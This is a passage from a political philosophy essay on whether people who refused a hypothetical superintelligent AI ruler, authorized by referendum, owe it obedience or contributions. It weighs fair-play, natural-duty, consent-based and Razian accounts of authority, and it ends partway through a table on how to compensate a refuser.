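On Klosko's account, a scheme can bind people who never accepted its benefits if it meets three conditions. It must supply something indispensable to an acceptable life, such as physical security. Its benefits must clearly outweigh its burdens for the community and its typical member. Both must be shared fairly. The scheme's members must prove all this because they are the ones making demands. Klosko thinks the outnumbered defenders of the Alamo could not have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight, because they had too little chance of success to justify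 the burden.

Klosko then extends the argument to dispensable goods, such as parks. Once someone is obliged to support a scheme because it provides indispensable goods, she must also support its other services unless she can show that the whole package burdens her more than it benefits her, or has become unfair. This step would greatly increase what a refuser owes, because a superintelligent ruler could attach almost any service to its protection against epidemics. It is also the weakest step in the argument, because Klosko himself says that many dispensable goods together cannot create an obligation, and that it seems tyrannical to try to impose one on that basis. It is hard to see why attaching them to an indispensable good should make so much difference.

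### Goods that nobody can withhold

Arneson takes a position between these two. He drops the requirement of acceptance, but limits the principle to goods that a scheme must provide to everyone in a group or to no one. Farmers who guard a valley against bandits, for example, can't leave one farm unprotected. He adds that the providers may use force against someone who benefits regardless of her wishes only if she cannot avoid the good. If they could have left her out or agreed on terms with her beforehand, but did neither, the good was a gift and they may not demand a contribution from her.

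Arneson thinks that when a good can be neither withheld nor avoided, obligation can't sensibly depend on accepting it, because people have no choice. He also thinks people can treat others unfairly without setting out to exploit them. If robbers break open a cash register near you and the money lands in your lap, you do wrong by keeping it, even though you never sought it. Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) likewise argues that failing to contribute can be unfair even if you didn't voluntarily accept the benefit. The cash example is not a close parallel, however, because you can give the money back, whereas someone who refused protection can't return the safety it gives her.

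Some critics call it paternalistic to impose a benefit on someone and then make her contribute to it. Arneson replies that the purpose of forcing her to contribute is to protect the people who would otherwise carry her share, not to benefit her. That is a fair answer to the charge, but it does not show that she owes anything. Arneson concedes that when a good reaches people whether or not they want it, supporters and critics of the fair-play principle may have reached a fundamental disagreement.

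Arneson's principle could apply to fewer benefits under a superintelligent ruler. He expects that cooperators would happily exclude people who decline to pay if technology made it possible, and such a ruler could probably do this for medicine, electricity and much else. American law already lets many Amish people give up social insurance and stop paying for it. The ruler could also discuss terms with every refuser in advance, which no ordinary government has the staff to do. If it could exclude a refuser or ask her first but does neither, its help is a gift. The principle would then apply mostly to clean air, peace and freedom from epidemics.

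The three accounts give different answers about what a refuser would owe, assuming that other people bear real costs to provide each benefit.

| Benefit | Simmons | Arneson | Klosko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care she asks for | A share of the cost | Whatever terms she agreed to | A share of the cost |
| Hospital care she refused but received | Nothing | Nothing; it was a gift | Nothing |
| Freedom from epidemics | Nothing, unless she thinks it worth the price | A fair share | A fair share, unless she has a good reason for rejecting it |
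| Beautiful public gardens | Nothing, unless she thinks them worth the price | A fair share, if they are worth its cost | A fair share, if they come with indispensable goods |

### Refusers who mean it

Klosko later considered people who explicitly decline a benefit. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), he imagines that Beth will die without a kidney transplant. An organ-sharing group offers her a kidney and she declines, but the doctors sedate her and operate anyway. Klosko agrees that she owes the group nothing, even though it saved her life, because it could have respected her choice.

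Klosko thinks national defence is different from a kidney, because someone who turns down a kidney normally goes without it, which gives people reason to believe her. Someone who turns down defence stays just as safe and may avoid paying for it, so she has a reason to pretend she doesn't want it, or even to convince herself that she doesn't. Klosko therefore wants refusers to be sincere and to have reasonable grounds, including some account of how they would manage without the benefit. A man who says he doesn't need an army because he owns a pistol fails this test. A devout pacifist who would accept the consequences of having no army may pass, though he may still owe something for other public goods.

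Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, raises probably the most serious objection to Klosko. Any rational person would want a good that is necessary for a decent life, but it doesn't follow that everyone does want it. Klosko could say that refusers owe a share because they would choose the good if they were rational, but that would base their duty on imaginary consent, which he says he does not do. If he says instead that the good benefits them whether they want it or not, he lets other people impose a benefit on them and then restrict their liberty because of it.

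In Renzo's example, a virus spreads and the government puts an antidote in the water of everyone who pays a special tax. Anna declines it, knowing that she will die early without it, but the government secretly gives it to her anyway. Renzo argues that she has no duty of fairness to pay the tax, although she may owe gratitude. Klosko can accept this, since the government could have left the antidote out of her water. But the example shows that receiving a benefit, even a life-saving one, does not by itself create a duty of fairness to pay for it. Klosko's remaining reason for treating defence differently is largely that people are tempted to refuse insincerely and that this is hard to detect. That is a good reason to question whether someone's refusal is sincere, but it does not give a person who sincerely refuses a duty to pay.

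Renzo draws a similar distinction. A refuser owes a share only if she would stop refusing without the beliefs that her wish to avoid contributing had produced. But officials can't observe her motives directly, so they are permitted to treat her as if she owed a share when she can't give plausible reasons for refusing. In the terms used here, they may have permission to coerce her even though she has no duty to obey. A superintelligent ruler would have less excuse for such mistakes if it could recognize sincerity better than any tribunal. A refuser could still object to being examined about her motives by a ruler she rejected.

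Many refusers would want safety, but from people they can vote out of office. If Klosko asked how they would manage without the ruler, they could point to the human governments that ran police forces and hospitals before the referendum. That is a much better answer than saying they would protect themselves with a pistol. The majority would reply that those governments did the job worse, but a refuser may still prefer them because of the burden of living under the ruler. Suppose she values the ruler's protection at 100 and puts the burden of obeying it at 60. She values a human government's protection at 70 and puts the burden of obeying it at 20. The ruler leaves her 40 better off than having no protection, but 10 worse off than having the human government.

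Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, agrees that such lost opportunities count as burdens, but denies that a benefit must take the form someone most prefers to be worth its burdens. Otherwise anyone could escape an obligation to support a police force by imagining a slightly better one. Arneson requires only that a scheme be good enough, but adds that a scheme does harm if it blocks a significantly better one. The majority and the refusers disagree about whether human government is significantly better.

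The refusers' case is stronger if their alternative could work. A lone city dweller can't have a human government unless millions of her neighbours give up the ruler. The valley of four thousand already has enough willing people to run its own courts and clinics, so it can decline the ruler's versions without asking anyone outside to give up anything. It can't protect itself from pandemics alone, because infections can spread into the valley from outside.

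### When nobody else makes a sacrifice

All these accounts assume that other people give something up. None of these philosophers considers a ruler that supplies security and medicine while requiring almost no sacrifice from people, but their reasoning suggests that people who declined these benefits would owe very little.

In a valley of 73 households that posts one sentry every night, each household would serve five nights a year. If one household refused, the other 72 would have to cover its five nights and could reasonably complain. If a superintelligent ruler then replaced the sentries with machines that need no human attention, the refusing household would be as safe as before, but its neighbours would no longer serve any nights on its behalf. When *N* households equally share a total human burden *C*, each owes *C*/*N*, which approaches zero as *C* does.

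The machines may still need land, energy or money, and refusers could owe a share of whatever people give up to supply these. The enormous size of the benefit would not increase what they owe. Finley argues that fair play does not require cooperation, so a single provider might be able to claim something in return. But a ruler that gives up nothing would still have no burden for others to share.

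The remaining burden to consider is obedience, since Hart counted restraint as a burden and people who follow the ruler's rules restrain themselves. Whether a refuser owes them anything for this depends on what their restraint achieves. If people stay indoors during an outbreak, they protect the refuser from infection, and she would take unfair advantage of them by going out while she might be infectious. She owes them the same restraint, even if she never accepted the authority that organized it.

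Other orders do not benefit her. For example, the ruler might require everyone to file a monthly list of their belongings, although it already has the information. Her neighbours' lists do not make her safer, and filing her own would not help them. Arneson holds that failing to contribute is not unfair if the contribution would benefit nobody. Simmons is stricter about people who take part in a scheme. In his view, if a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, a participant shouldn't water his lawn even if half the town could do so harmlessly. But a refuser who has accepted nothing is not a participant, so this stricter rule does not apply to her.

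Obeying the same rules may also require more sacrifice from some people than from others. Someone who voted for the ruler gives up little by following rules she welcomes, while a refuser who obeyed would give up what she most wanted to keep. The majority could answer that many people voted no, lost and now obey reluctantly. These people have a better claim on the refuser than enthusiastic supporters do, since they make a sacrifice by obeying. Even so, they would have to show that their obedience benefits her. If it doesn't, their complaint is against the ruler for demanding it.

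It is also unclear why refusers would have to repay benefits by obeying. Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown argue that people who owe a return may choose its form. In one of their examples, a runner refuses to help clean the local paths but bakes cakes for the neighbours who do. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, accepts this for paths but not for defence. In his view, a young woman who owes two years of military service may not make documentaries about the army instead. He argues that people tend to overrate their own contributions and that essential goods need a coordinated plan. He would settle disagreements about what people owe by democratic vote, which he thinks treats everyone fairly even when nobody can prove who is right.

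Klosko's argument is much weaker under a superintelligent ruler. Such a ruler could probably compare contributions more accurately than people do, and fit cooks and film-makers into a workable plan. A democratic vote also couldn't settle what refusers owe, because the referendum gave the ruler the final say.

Klosko does have a good point about people who exempt themselves. If an army needs only half of those eligible, he says, it should choose them by a fair method such as a lottery, because nobody may just decide to be in the half that stays home. This complicates the case of the nurse who knows by the eighth day of quarantine that she can't infect anyone. Other equally harmless people may be staying indoors because the rule is easier to maintain without exceptions. If their compliance is really needed to maintain the rule, she has a reason not to climb out of the window, because she would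 be taking a freedom that they have given up. But if the ruler can check each person's test and let the harmless ones out, keeping them in benefits nobody.

### What each refuser owes

The case for a duty of fair play is strongest for dangers like infection and pollution, where the refuser and everyone else protect each other through restraint. This case covers the independent, the valley and the conscientious refuser. It works only if Arneson or Klosko is right that people can owe the duty without having accepted the benefit, and on Klosko's account a refuser who sincerely and reasonably rejects the protection may not owe it. Cases like the quarantine make it hard to insist that acceptance is always required.

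The conscientious refuser may also owe a share of what other people spend on services he chooses to use. That share is negligible if they spend almost nothing. He can avoid owing it by not using the services, but this is a real choice only if he can get treatment elsewhere.

The independent probably owes nothing for police protection if the ruler has forbidden her to protect herself. Nozick thinks that people who forbid others' merely risky acts for their own security must make up for the disadvantage this causes, which he calls the principle of compensation. The ruler may therefore have to protect her to make up for disarming her, and Finley holds that a scheme that only makes up for a harm creates no debt. If one city pollutes another's air and then cleans it up, the second city doesn't have to help pay for the cleanup. The valley also owes nothing for courts, schools and clinics that it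 declines and the ruler could withhold.

Refusers would owe these debts to the people who bear the burdens, and only while those people bear them. The debts don't include a duty to obey the ruler just because it commands. Someone who sincerely wants none of the ruler's benefits may owe nothing under fair play, but she could still have duties that don't depend on what she receives, such as a samaritan duty to rescue people from serious peril.

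## Duties that hold without consent

Anyone who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond has a duty to do so, even if they never agreed to rescue people. Philosophers call this a natural duty, meaning a moral duty that everyone has without having done anything to acquire it. If people had a natural duty to obey the ruler, refusing to consent would not release dissenters from it. Four arguments for the view that dissenters must obey even if they refuse consent start from justice, rescue, a supposed duty to consent, and the reasons people already have for acting.

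### Neighbours who need a common judge

Immanuel Kant argued that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature, meaning life without shared laws and courts. Even if they were "ever so good natured and righteous", he wrote, they could never be certain of their safety, because each would act on his own view of what is just. When two people claim the same field, neither can hold it securely until they have a judge in common. Kant concluded that someone who claims a thing may compel whoever disputes the claim to enter a common legal order with him. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, quotes the main steps of this argument and builds on it.

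This is a serious problem for the independent because, even if she is scrupulously fair, a neighbour who disagrees with her about a broken fence depends on her judgment in much the way she refuses to depend on the ruler's. Kant would let the neighbour take her before a common court whether or not she consented.

The valley of four thousand is in a better position, because it already has courts for its own quarrels. Waldron says that people can't wait until every possible conflict can be settled at once, so they should first form a legal order with their near neighbours and extend it as their dealings spread. The valley lacks a common judge for disputes with outsiders, for example over a river that runs through both territories. Under Kant's argument, it would have a duty to accept a judge for the river, but not to close its family court. An advocate of the ruler could say that trade, pollution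 and disease now connect everyone, so the legal order has to cover the planet. That supports worldwide law on those subjects, which human governments could also make by treaty. Kant himself preferred a federation of free states, and in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he warned that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism.

Kant's reasoning can also count against the ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes a modern version by the philosopher Anna Stilz, in which lawlessness is wrong because some people impose their own idea of justice on others. On her account, law solves this problem only if it gives everyone equal rights, comes from a procedure that weighs everyone's interests equally, and gives everyone it coerces a voice in that procedure. A benevolent ruler could meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third once voting has ended.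 A refuser can then complain that the majority is imposing its idea of justice on her, which Kant would not let the independent do to her neighbours.

### The duty to support just institutions

John Rawls turned the idea into a general duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". He added a duty to help create just institutions that don't exist yet, if this isn't too burdensome. Both duties apply to people whether or not they have agreed to them.

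How just an institution must be is less clear. Rawls required it to be as just as one could reasonably expect in the circumstances. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, finds this too vague and proposes that institutions are just enough if keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing them with others or with none. Walton does not discuss the referendum, but this test could imply that if the ruler would bring about more justice than parliaments do, everyone, including the refuser, had a duty to help install it even before the votes were counted, unless the burden on them was too great.

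That conclusion depends on whether justice includes having a say. Someone who thinks justice is only about how people fare should probably accept it. Rawls could not, because his first principle of justice guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, including the right to vote. Walton notes that he also denied that the duty binds a minority permanently deprived of such liberties. In later work, Rawls allowed that a "decent" society could impose real duties on its members without being a liberal democracy, but only if they had a substantial role in political decisions. A ruler that consulted people seriously might meet this weaker requirement, although consultation would not give anyone a share in the final decision.

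Waldron likewise says most of us think a political institution is just only if it settles disagreements by some form of voting among the people it governs, with regular appeals to their consent. A single referendum is not a regular appeal, so even a competent and benevolent ruler may not be just in the sense that Rawls and Waldron need.

### Why this institution and not another

Simmons objects that a duty to support just institutions would bind people equally to every just institution. A New Zealander would owe France's courts the same support as New Zealand's. He thinks any account of political obligation must explain why people owe obedience to one society in particular, and he calls this the particularity requirement.

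Waldron answers by distinguishing two relations people can have to an institution. Suppose a court has to divide a fund equally between Ann and Ben. Neither may take more than half, and both must accept the court's ruling if they disagree about what half is. Everyone else only has to refrain from sabotaging the division. Ann and Ben are insiders because the court exists partly to do justice to their claims, and everyone else is an outsider.

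Even outsiders have a duty not to obstruct another country's police and courts. In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing an activist. French officials then gave the New Zealand police little help, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Waldron argues that this obstruction was wrong in itself. Consent can't explain why, because the officials had never agreed to New Zealand's laws, and neither can fair play, because they had probably gained nothing from those laws.

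Refusers are asking to be outsiders, who leave the ruler's courts alone and are left alone in return. Waldron would reply that a person can't choose this status for herself. She is an insider if the institution exists partly to settle her claims along with other people's, and she must accept its rulings if it is just and effective and there is good reason to recognise it rather than a rival. There is usually good reason to recognise an institution that is dominant and unchallenged. If rivals compete, people may have reason to back the one with more popular support.

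The referendum now has a smaller role than Locke or Rousseau gave it. Waldron treats such consent as a nomination rather than a promise. A majority can't promise on a refuser's behalf, but it can pick out the institution that everyone already had a duty to support. This argument doesn't depend on whether the refuser ever joined the group that voted, and it is probably the best argument against her that relies on the vote.

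Simmons gives a counterexample to this kind of argument. Some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which finds jobs for philosophers, pays them benefits and charges dues, all with perfect fairness. The institute then expands eastward and asks Simmons for dues. He thinks he owes nothing, because people can't force an institution on him just by running it justly.

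Waldron agrees about the dues, but for a different reason. The Institute treats its members fairly, but justice doesn't require anyone to give philosophers special help. If the Montanans were helping homeless people who were entitled to more than they received, and no other organisation was doing the job, Waldron thinks everyone who learned of it might have to send a cheque. He admits this is uncomfortable but suspects the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

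Waldron's reply protects refusers more than he may have intended, because it limits the duty to supporting work that justice requires and that nobody else is doing. Preventing epidemics qualifies, but planting beautiful gardens or running courts for a valley that has its own does not. If the ruler is the only institution left because it closed the others, its being the only one is a poor reason to owe it support. Similarly, *Philosophy 33*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that Simmons could find Waldron's argument circular, because states decide whose claims a principle covers and then present themselves as the obvious body to administer it.

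Simmons has since pressed the point with a case of annexation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If one liberal democracy conquered another and gave the conquered people full citizenship, the Kantian argument seems to imply that they would immediately owe the conqueror obedience. Simmons takes this to refute the argument. Walton rejects the particularity requirement altogether, because a person can have duties to several institutions and weigh them when they conflict. On that view, the valley's inhabitants might owe something to both the ruler and their own council. This is more believable than the claim that they owe undivided allegiance to a newcomer, but it falls far short of giving the ruler final authority.

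### Rescue at a reasonable cost

Christopher Heath Wellman and Simmons take opposite sides in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005). Wellman accepts that governments coerce people who never agreed to it and that this needs a justification. In his view, benefits to the people coerced are not enough, just as an investment company may not take over your savings even if it would manage them better. But he thinks benefits to others can be enough, because of the dangers they face.

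In Wellman's main example, Amy has a seizure and will die unless Beth drives her to hospital. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is away. Beth may take it without asking. She would not be permitted to take it if a taxi were available, or to cut off Cathy's arm even if that were the only way to save Amy. *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* recounts a version for groups, in which three women each own part of a bus. A mechanic may take the parts, build the bus and use it to carry people out of danger.

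Wellman needs three claims to extend this to governments:

- States provide vitally important benefits.
- People could not have these benefits without states.
- States can provide them without imposing unreasonable costs on the people they coerce.

Wellman supports the second claim by describing what would happen if the state vanished. Well-meaning people would still disagree about who owned what. Those tempted to steal would have less to fear, and their victims would stop producing things that others could take. People would also punish offences against themselves, sometimes punishing the wrong person or punishing too harshly, and the other side would retaliate. He thinks each problem would worsen the others.

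If Wellman is right, the state may coerce a refuser in order to rescue her neighbours. That would establish the state's legitimacy but not her duty to obey, since the state wouldn't collapse if she alone disobeyed. Wellman therefore grounds the duty in fairness, treating obedience as each person's fair share of the common work of rescue.

Simmons replies that duties of rescue are occasional. A passer-by must pull the child out of the pond, but someone who lives next to it doesn't have to serve as a lifeguard for the rest of her life, under another person's orders. Needs that never end, such as poverty, call for charity, which leaves people some freedom to choose whom to help and how. A duty of rescue also doesn't require people to support one particular ruler, since a taxpayer might save more lives by sending her money to a famine relief organisation. Wellman answers that lawlessness, unlike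 hunger, can end only if people generally comply with one set of rules.

The dispute remains open. Klosko, in *Duties to assist others and political obligations*, argues that principles of rescue can't replace the traditional grounds for obedience, though they can add to them. Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons' Critique of Natural Duty Approaches*, finds faults in Wellman's argument but thinks several of Simmons's objections fail. Critics often ask why a state that exists to rescue people should favour its own poor over hungrier foreigners. A superintelligent ruler of the whole world would at least avoid this criticism, because no one would be a foreigner.

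It would have more trouble with Wellman's second claim. He compares life under a state with life without one, but the refuser compares life under the ruler with life under human governments, which had already kept many people out of chaos. The ruler's supporters must therefore point to dangers those governments leave in place, such as incurable diseases and wars between great powers. Finding cures may not require anyone to rule. The case for necessity looks strongest for stopping wars between states, which might require a ruler strong enough to hold all of them to the peace.

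The loss also seems different. Cathy gets her car back after Beth's one drive, but the ruler would take away a refuser's share in governing herself and never return it, even after the emergency was over. It is hard to say whether saving many lives would justify that loss, and the car example does not settle the question.

### Obstructing and abstaining

Wellman believes that states can't work without coercing virtually everyone in their territory. This is plausible for human governments, which have limited money, information and police. A superintelligent ruler might be able to protect everyone without the help of those who refuse its rule, and then it would not need to coerce them in order to rescue others.

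Suppose a city of 100,000 households has an early-warning system for new viruses. Sewer sensors detect the viruses, and households file weekly symptom reports. The ruler needs 70,000 reports to trace an outbreak in time. Tomas refuses to file any because he never accepted the ruler and won't work for it. Ines rips out the sensors under her street, which also cover 5,000 other households.

If 6,000 households refuse to report, the ruler still receives 94,000 reports. Tomas's silence endangers nobody, so the need to rescue others does not justify forcing him to speak. Ines, however, delays the warning for 5,000 households that have no other protection, so the ruler may stop her, first by locking the manhole and then with stronger measures if the lock fails. Kant, Waldron and Wellman can all agree on this, and it holds whether Ines is an insider or an outsider.

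The answer for Tomas changes if many others also refuse. If 40,000 of the 100,000 households refuse, the ruler gets only 60,000 of the 70,000 reports it needs. It may then have a case for compelling 10,000 of the refusers, chosen by lot, but not all of them. If it later learns to trace outbreaks from air samples alone, it no longer needs any reports.

An advocate may object that people who file reports will stop once they see Tomas excused. If so, compelling him might be necessary after all. But a very capable ruler could test this prediction in a few districts before acting on it. Those who report might also complain that excusing him is unfair, but this complaint would have force only if their effort were still protecting him.

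So where the ruler has all the help it needs, the samaritan duty requires only that people not obstruct the rescue. The conscientious refuser can easily comply, but the independent can't always, because punishing people on her own judgment goes beyond abstaining and may injure someone innocent. Ines's duty is also not a duty to obey, since ripping out the sensors would have been just as wrong if a charity had installed them.

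### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund tries to keep the binding force of consent without requiring anyone to consent. He begins *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* by observing that people have many moral obligations without consenting to them, such as the obligation to help someone in need. Most philosophers who stress consent accept this, and Estlund asks why they make an exception for the obligation to do as one is told.

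Estlund's best-known example is a plane crash. A flight attendant organising help for the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says, and he refuses, perhaps out of laziness. Nearly everyone agrees that he acts wrongly. Estlund adds that the passenger is still under her authority and can't escape it by refusing to accept it when he ought to.

In *Normative consent and authority*, Estlund argues that a refusal to consent can be void, just as an agreement can. If someone agrees to a contract at gunpoint, the agreement is void, and the parties stand as if it had never happened. Estlund thinks a refusal is void when it is wrong to refuse. A void refusal leaves things as if the person had validly consented, and even people who think authority depends on consent agree that valid consent normally establishes it. He calls the resulting basis for authority normative consent.

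Estlund's argument would impose much heavier duties on refusers than Wellman's, which requires them to contribute to a rescue. Under Estlund's, a wrongful refusal would have the same effect as consent, so refusers would be bound by every command that their consent would have covered.

Critics say that a wrongful refusal is still a refusal. Someone who promised to marry and cruelly walks away from the altar has done wrong, but he isn't married. Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, gives the related case of a starving man who takes food from your plentiful stores. You have a duty to let him, and you do, but you are angry and would have refused if you had a choice, so you have allowed it without consenting. Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, likewise argues that voiding a refusal doesn't establish authority.

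Frank also poses a dilemma. The duty behind the supposed consent may already require exactly what you would be consenting to. You must not kill your neighbour, so it is pointless to add that you must consent not to. Alternatively, the duty may be less specific. If you have agreed to lend each neighbour one garden tool a month, you must consent to lend something, but you may choose between the rake and the hedge trimmer. A duty to obey the law must therefore either exist already, in which case consent adds nothing, or follow from a looser duty that people could fulfil in some other way.

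The second possibility suits many refusers. If they have a duty to help protect people from violence and disease, they might fulfil it by consenting to a human government, or to a treaty between the valley and its neighbours. Such a duty would make it wrong to refuse every arrangement, but wouldn't by itself make it wrong to refuse the superintelligent ruler.

Estlund answers the charge that consent adds nothing by arguing that a promise to obey gives other people an assurance they would not have if everyone merely happened to comply. Real promises do give that assurance, but the passenger who says no has reassured nobody, and treating his refusal as void doesn't change what the other passengers can expect from him. Edmundson (2011) concludes more generally that theories like Estlund's don't have enough of consent's virtues to justify political obligation.

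The passenger's duty in the crash has a simpler explanation. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, considers a leader who takes charge in a disaster and gives the right orders. People should do what she tells them, but it doesn't follow that she has authority over them. The passenger should carry the bandages because people are bleeding and the attendant's plan will reach them. If the attendant sends him to the left side of the cabin when the right would have been slightly better, he should still go, because two rival plans would be worse than one imperfect plan. If she orders him to polish her shoes, he has no reason to do it. The need for coordinated help explains all three cases.

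### Experts and bosses

Normative consent might seem to favour the most capable ruler available, and a superintelligent ruler would be the extreme case. Hall argues in a thesis that, if normative consent worked at all, it would bind people to knowledge-based procedures rather than democratic ones, because knowledge-based procedures are better at solving the problems that make refusal wrong.

Estlund has a separate argument against this step. His *Democratic Authority* (2007) opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to greater weight, but that it is difficult to find out which one is wiser. According to Trejo-Mathys in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what politics should achieve, but denies that their knowledge gives them authority. Estlund calls the inference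 from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a chess champion who can see your best move has no right to move your pieces.

Estlund argues in part that rule over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A superintelligent ruler would weaken this argument. After it had cured several diseases, few reasonable people would deny that it knew more medicine than they did. They could still dispute whether it was wiser about what matters in life, since curing diseases wouldn't show that. Even someone who accepted that it was wiser in every way could deny that this gave it a right to command.

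The distinction also explains why people in the plane crash should follow the attendant. She may know less about wounds than a surgeon in row 12, but somebody has to coordinate the rescue and she is already doing it. By the same reasoning, the ruler's intelligence alone can't make it wrong to refuse to obey. Refusing might be wrong if there were an urgent need for coordination that only the ruler could meet, but only while that need lasted.

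### Doing better by one's own reasons

Joseph Raz offers the account of authority that a superintelligent ruler could satisfy most easily. On his service conception, authority exists to serve the people under it. A ruler has authority over a person on some matter if she would better act on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself.

Suppose a skier correctly judges whether a slope is safe on 80 days out of 100, while the local warden is right on 95. If she treats his closures as advice and overrules him whenever they disagree, she is following her own judgment and makes 20 mistakes instead of 5. To benefit from his skill, she has to let his decision replace her own. Raz therefore thinks that authoritative directives exclude some of the reasons people would otherwise weigh, rather than adding one more.

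This does not depend on the skier's consent or on any vote. Raz nevertheless thought that existing states have much less authority than they claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their authority is piecemeal, covering some people on some matters. In one of his examples, a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist about the safety of drugs, because she knows more than its officials do.

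A superintelligent ruler would close nearly all of these gaps, since no pharmacologist would know more than it did. The nurse in quarantine may know more about her own infection than an ordinary health department does, but not more than a ruler that can read her test. Obeying such a ruler would bring most refusers closer to their own goals of staying healthy, keeping their children safe and treating others justly. They could also check at least some of its results, as Rost thinks Raz's account requires.

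Raz's test can more easily show that ignoring a directive is foolish than that it wrongs anyone. The skier risks only her own life if she is alone on the mountain, but if she might bury a village, she owes it to the villagers to stay off the slope. Similarly, Wellman's investment company might serve your financial goals better than you do, which would be a good reason to hire it but wouldn't entitle it to seize your savings. So even a ruler that passes Raz's test may need a further argument to justify using force.

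Raz also holds that a directive binds only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose the ruler can predict that a woman would be happier married to Paul than to Peter. She might welcome the forecast, but if she married Paul because she had to obey, she would lose part of what makes a marriage worth having. Much the same is true of choosing a religion, a friend or a life's work. Choosing the dose of a heart drug is different because it matters very little who works it out.

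Raz's exception protects choices whose value comes partly from making them oneself. It is less clear that it protects self-government. An ordinary citizen never set the speed limit herself. A parliament did, and her one vote in millions barely affected who sat there. If she loses only that vote, the exception seems to give her little protection.

The valley has a better case because its four thousand people can meet, argue and change their rules, and they may value their school partly because they run it. Raz's exception concerns individuals, so extending it to a group is an inference, but a community can make roughly the same argument about its schools and festivals that the woman makes about her marriage. It can't make that argument about quarantine, where being right matters far more than who decides.

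Applying Raz's test to one matter at a time could also miss a larger loss. The ruler might take over irrigation one year, then policing, then the school timetable, and improve each. Every step could pass the test, and after thirty years the valley's people would decide almost nothing together and might no longer know how. A benevolent ruler might notice this and leave some decisions to them, even if they made a few mistakes. But if it also had the final say over which decisions were theirs, they would make those decisions only with its permission.

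The conscientious refuser is a different case because he believes he has a reason not to be ruled by a machine at all. If he is right, no directive can help him act on that reason, since obeying any directive would go against it. The ruler would have to show on each matter that the refuser's other reasons outweigh this one, which may be easy for an epidemic and hard for a weekly report that nobody needs. If he has no such reason, the ruler passes Raz's test for him as it does for anyone else. Raz's test can't settle whether he has this reason, because it starts from the reasons people really have, and the refusers and the majority disagree about whether people have a reason to rule themselves.

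## What compensation can and cannot make good

Suppose none of the arguments for binding refusers justifies binding Ruth, a retired bus driver who has refused the ruler from the start and doesn't endanger or obstruct anyone. The majority could still rule her and pay her for what she loses. Nozick's principle of compensation, which requires people who forbid risky acts to compensate those the ban disadvantages, would cover only part of her loss, because she objects to being ruled at all. By offering to pay her, the majority also concedes that it is taking something that was hers.

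### Taking at a set price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes ways of protecting an entitlement, which is something the law has decided a person may have or do. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so she can refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without her agreement if he pays a price set by a court or other public body, even if she would have asked for more. The same house can fall under both rules, since a neighbour can buy it only if the owner agrees, while the government can force her to sell it for a road.

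Ruling Ruth without her consent and paying her compensation would protect her freedom from the ruler only by a liability rule, which lets others take it if they pay for it. However generous the payment, this is a compulsory purchase, because she hasn't agreed to sell. If the ruler has final authority, it also sets the price of what it takes.

Calabresi and Melamed add that the law makes some entitlements inalienable, meaning people may not sell them even if they want to. For example, nobody may sell himself into slavery. If Rousseau was right that a people can't give away its will, self-government is also inalienable, and even those who voted yes could not trade theirs for cures. Ruth needs only the weaker claim that others may not trade hers away.

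The usual defence of compulsory purchase is that it prevents holdouts. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. A nearby town of 100,000 wants it for a park, and its citizens would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in all. Each owner values her parcel at $8,000, so the tract is worth $8 million to the owners, and everyone could gain from a sale. But the owners can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a parcel. If enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the total price rises above $10 million and the sale fails. A forced sale at a set price prevents this because owners can't raise the price by holding out.

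Paying market value also undercompensates owners who truthfully say their land is worth more to them. One man says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be lying, or he may be attached to the place. Officials can't easily tell, so they pay the market price, knowing it may be too little.

Unlike a bluffer, Ruth isn't holding out for a better price. The ruler could tell them apart by making everyone a single final offer and promising to leave alone anyone who declined. Bluffers would take the money, since no better offer would follow. But the test works only if the ruler keeps its promise, and a ruler that keeps it is following a property rule.

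The holdout defence is also weaker for a ruler than for a park. One missing parcel in the middle can spoil a park, but the ruler can usually protect a city without Ruth's submission. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some owners refuse to sell for sentimental reasons, but he can still acquire most of the coins. Forethought also expects superintelligent negotiators to make the cost of bargaining very small compared with what people gain from it. Calabresi and Melamed defend forced sales largely because bargaining costs too much, so such low costs would undermine much of their case, though it would remain strong for matters like infection control.

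### How much Ruth has lost

The size of the payment depends on what Ruth's present life is compared with. Suppose she scores how well her life is going, counting everything that matters to her. Before the ruler, her score was 50. The ruler's medicine has added 25 and being ruled by a machine has taken away 15, so she is now at 60. Her neighbour, who accepted the ruler, gets the same medicine without that loss, so he is at 75. If the ruler had never been authorized, human researchers would have found many of the same cures with ordinary AI tools, and Ruth would now be at 70.

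| Comparison | Score | Ruth's score now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life before the ruler | 50 | 60 | None; she is 10 better off |
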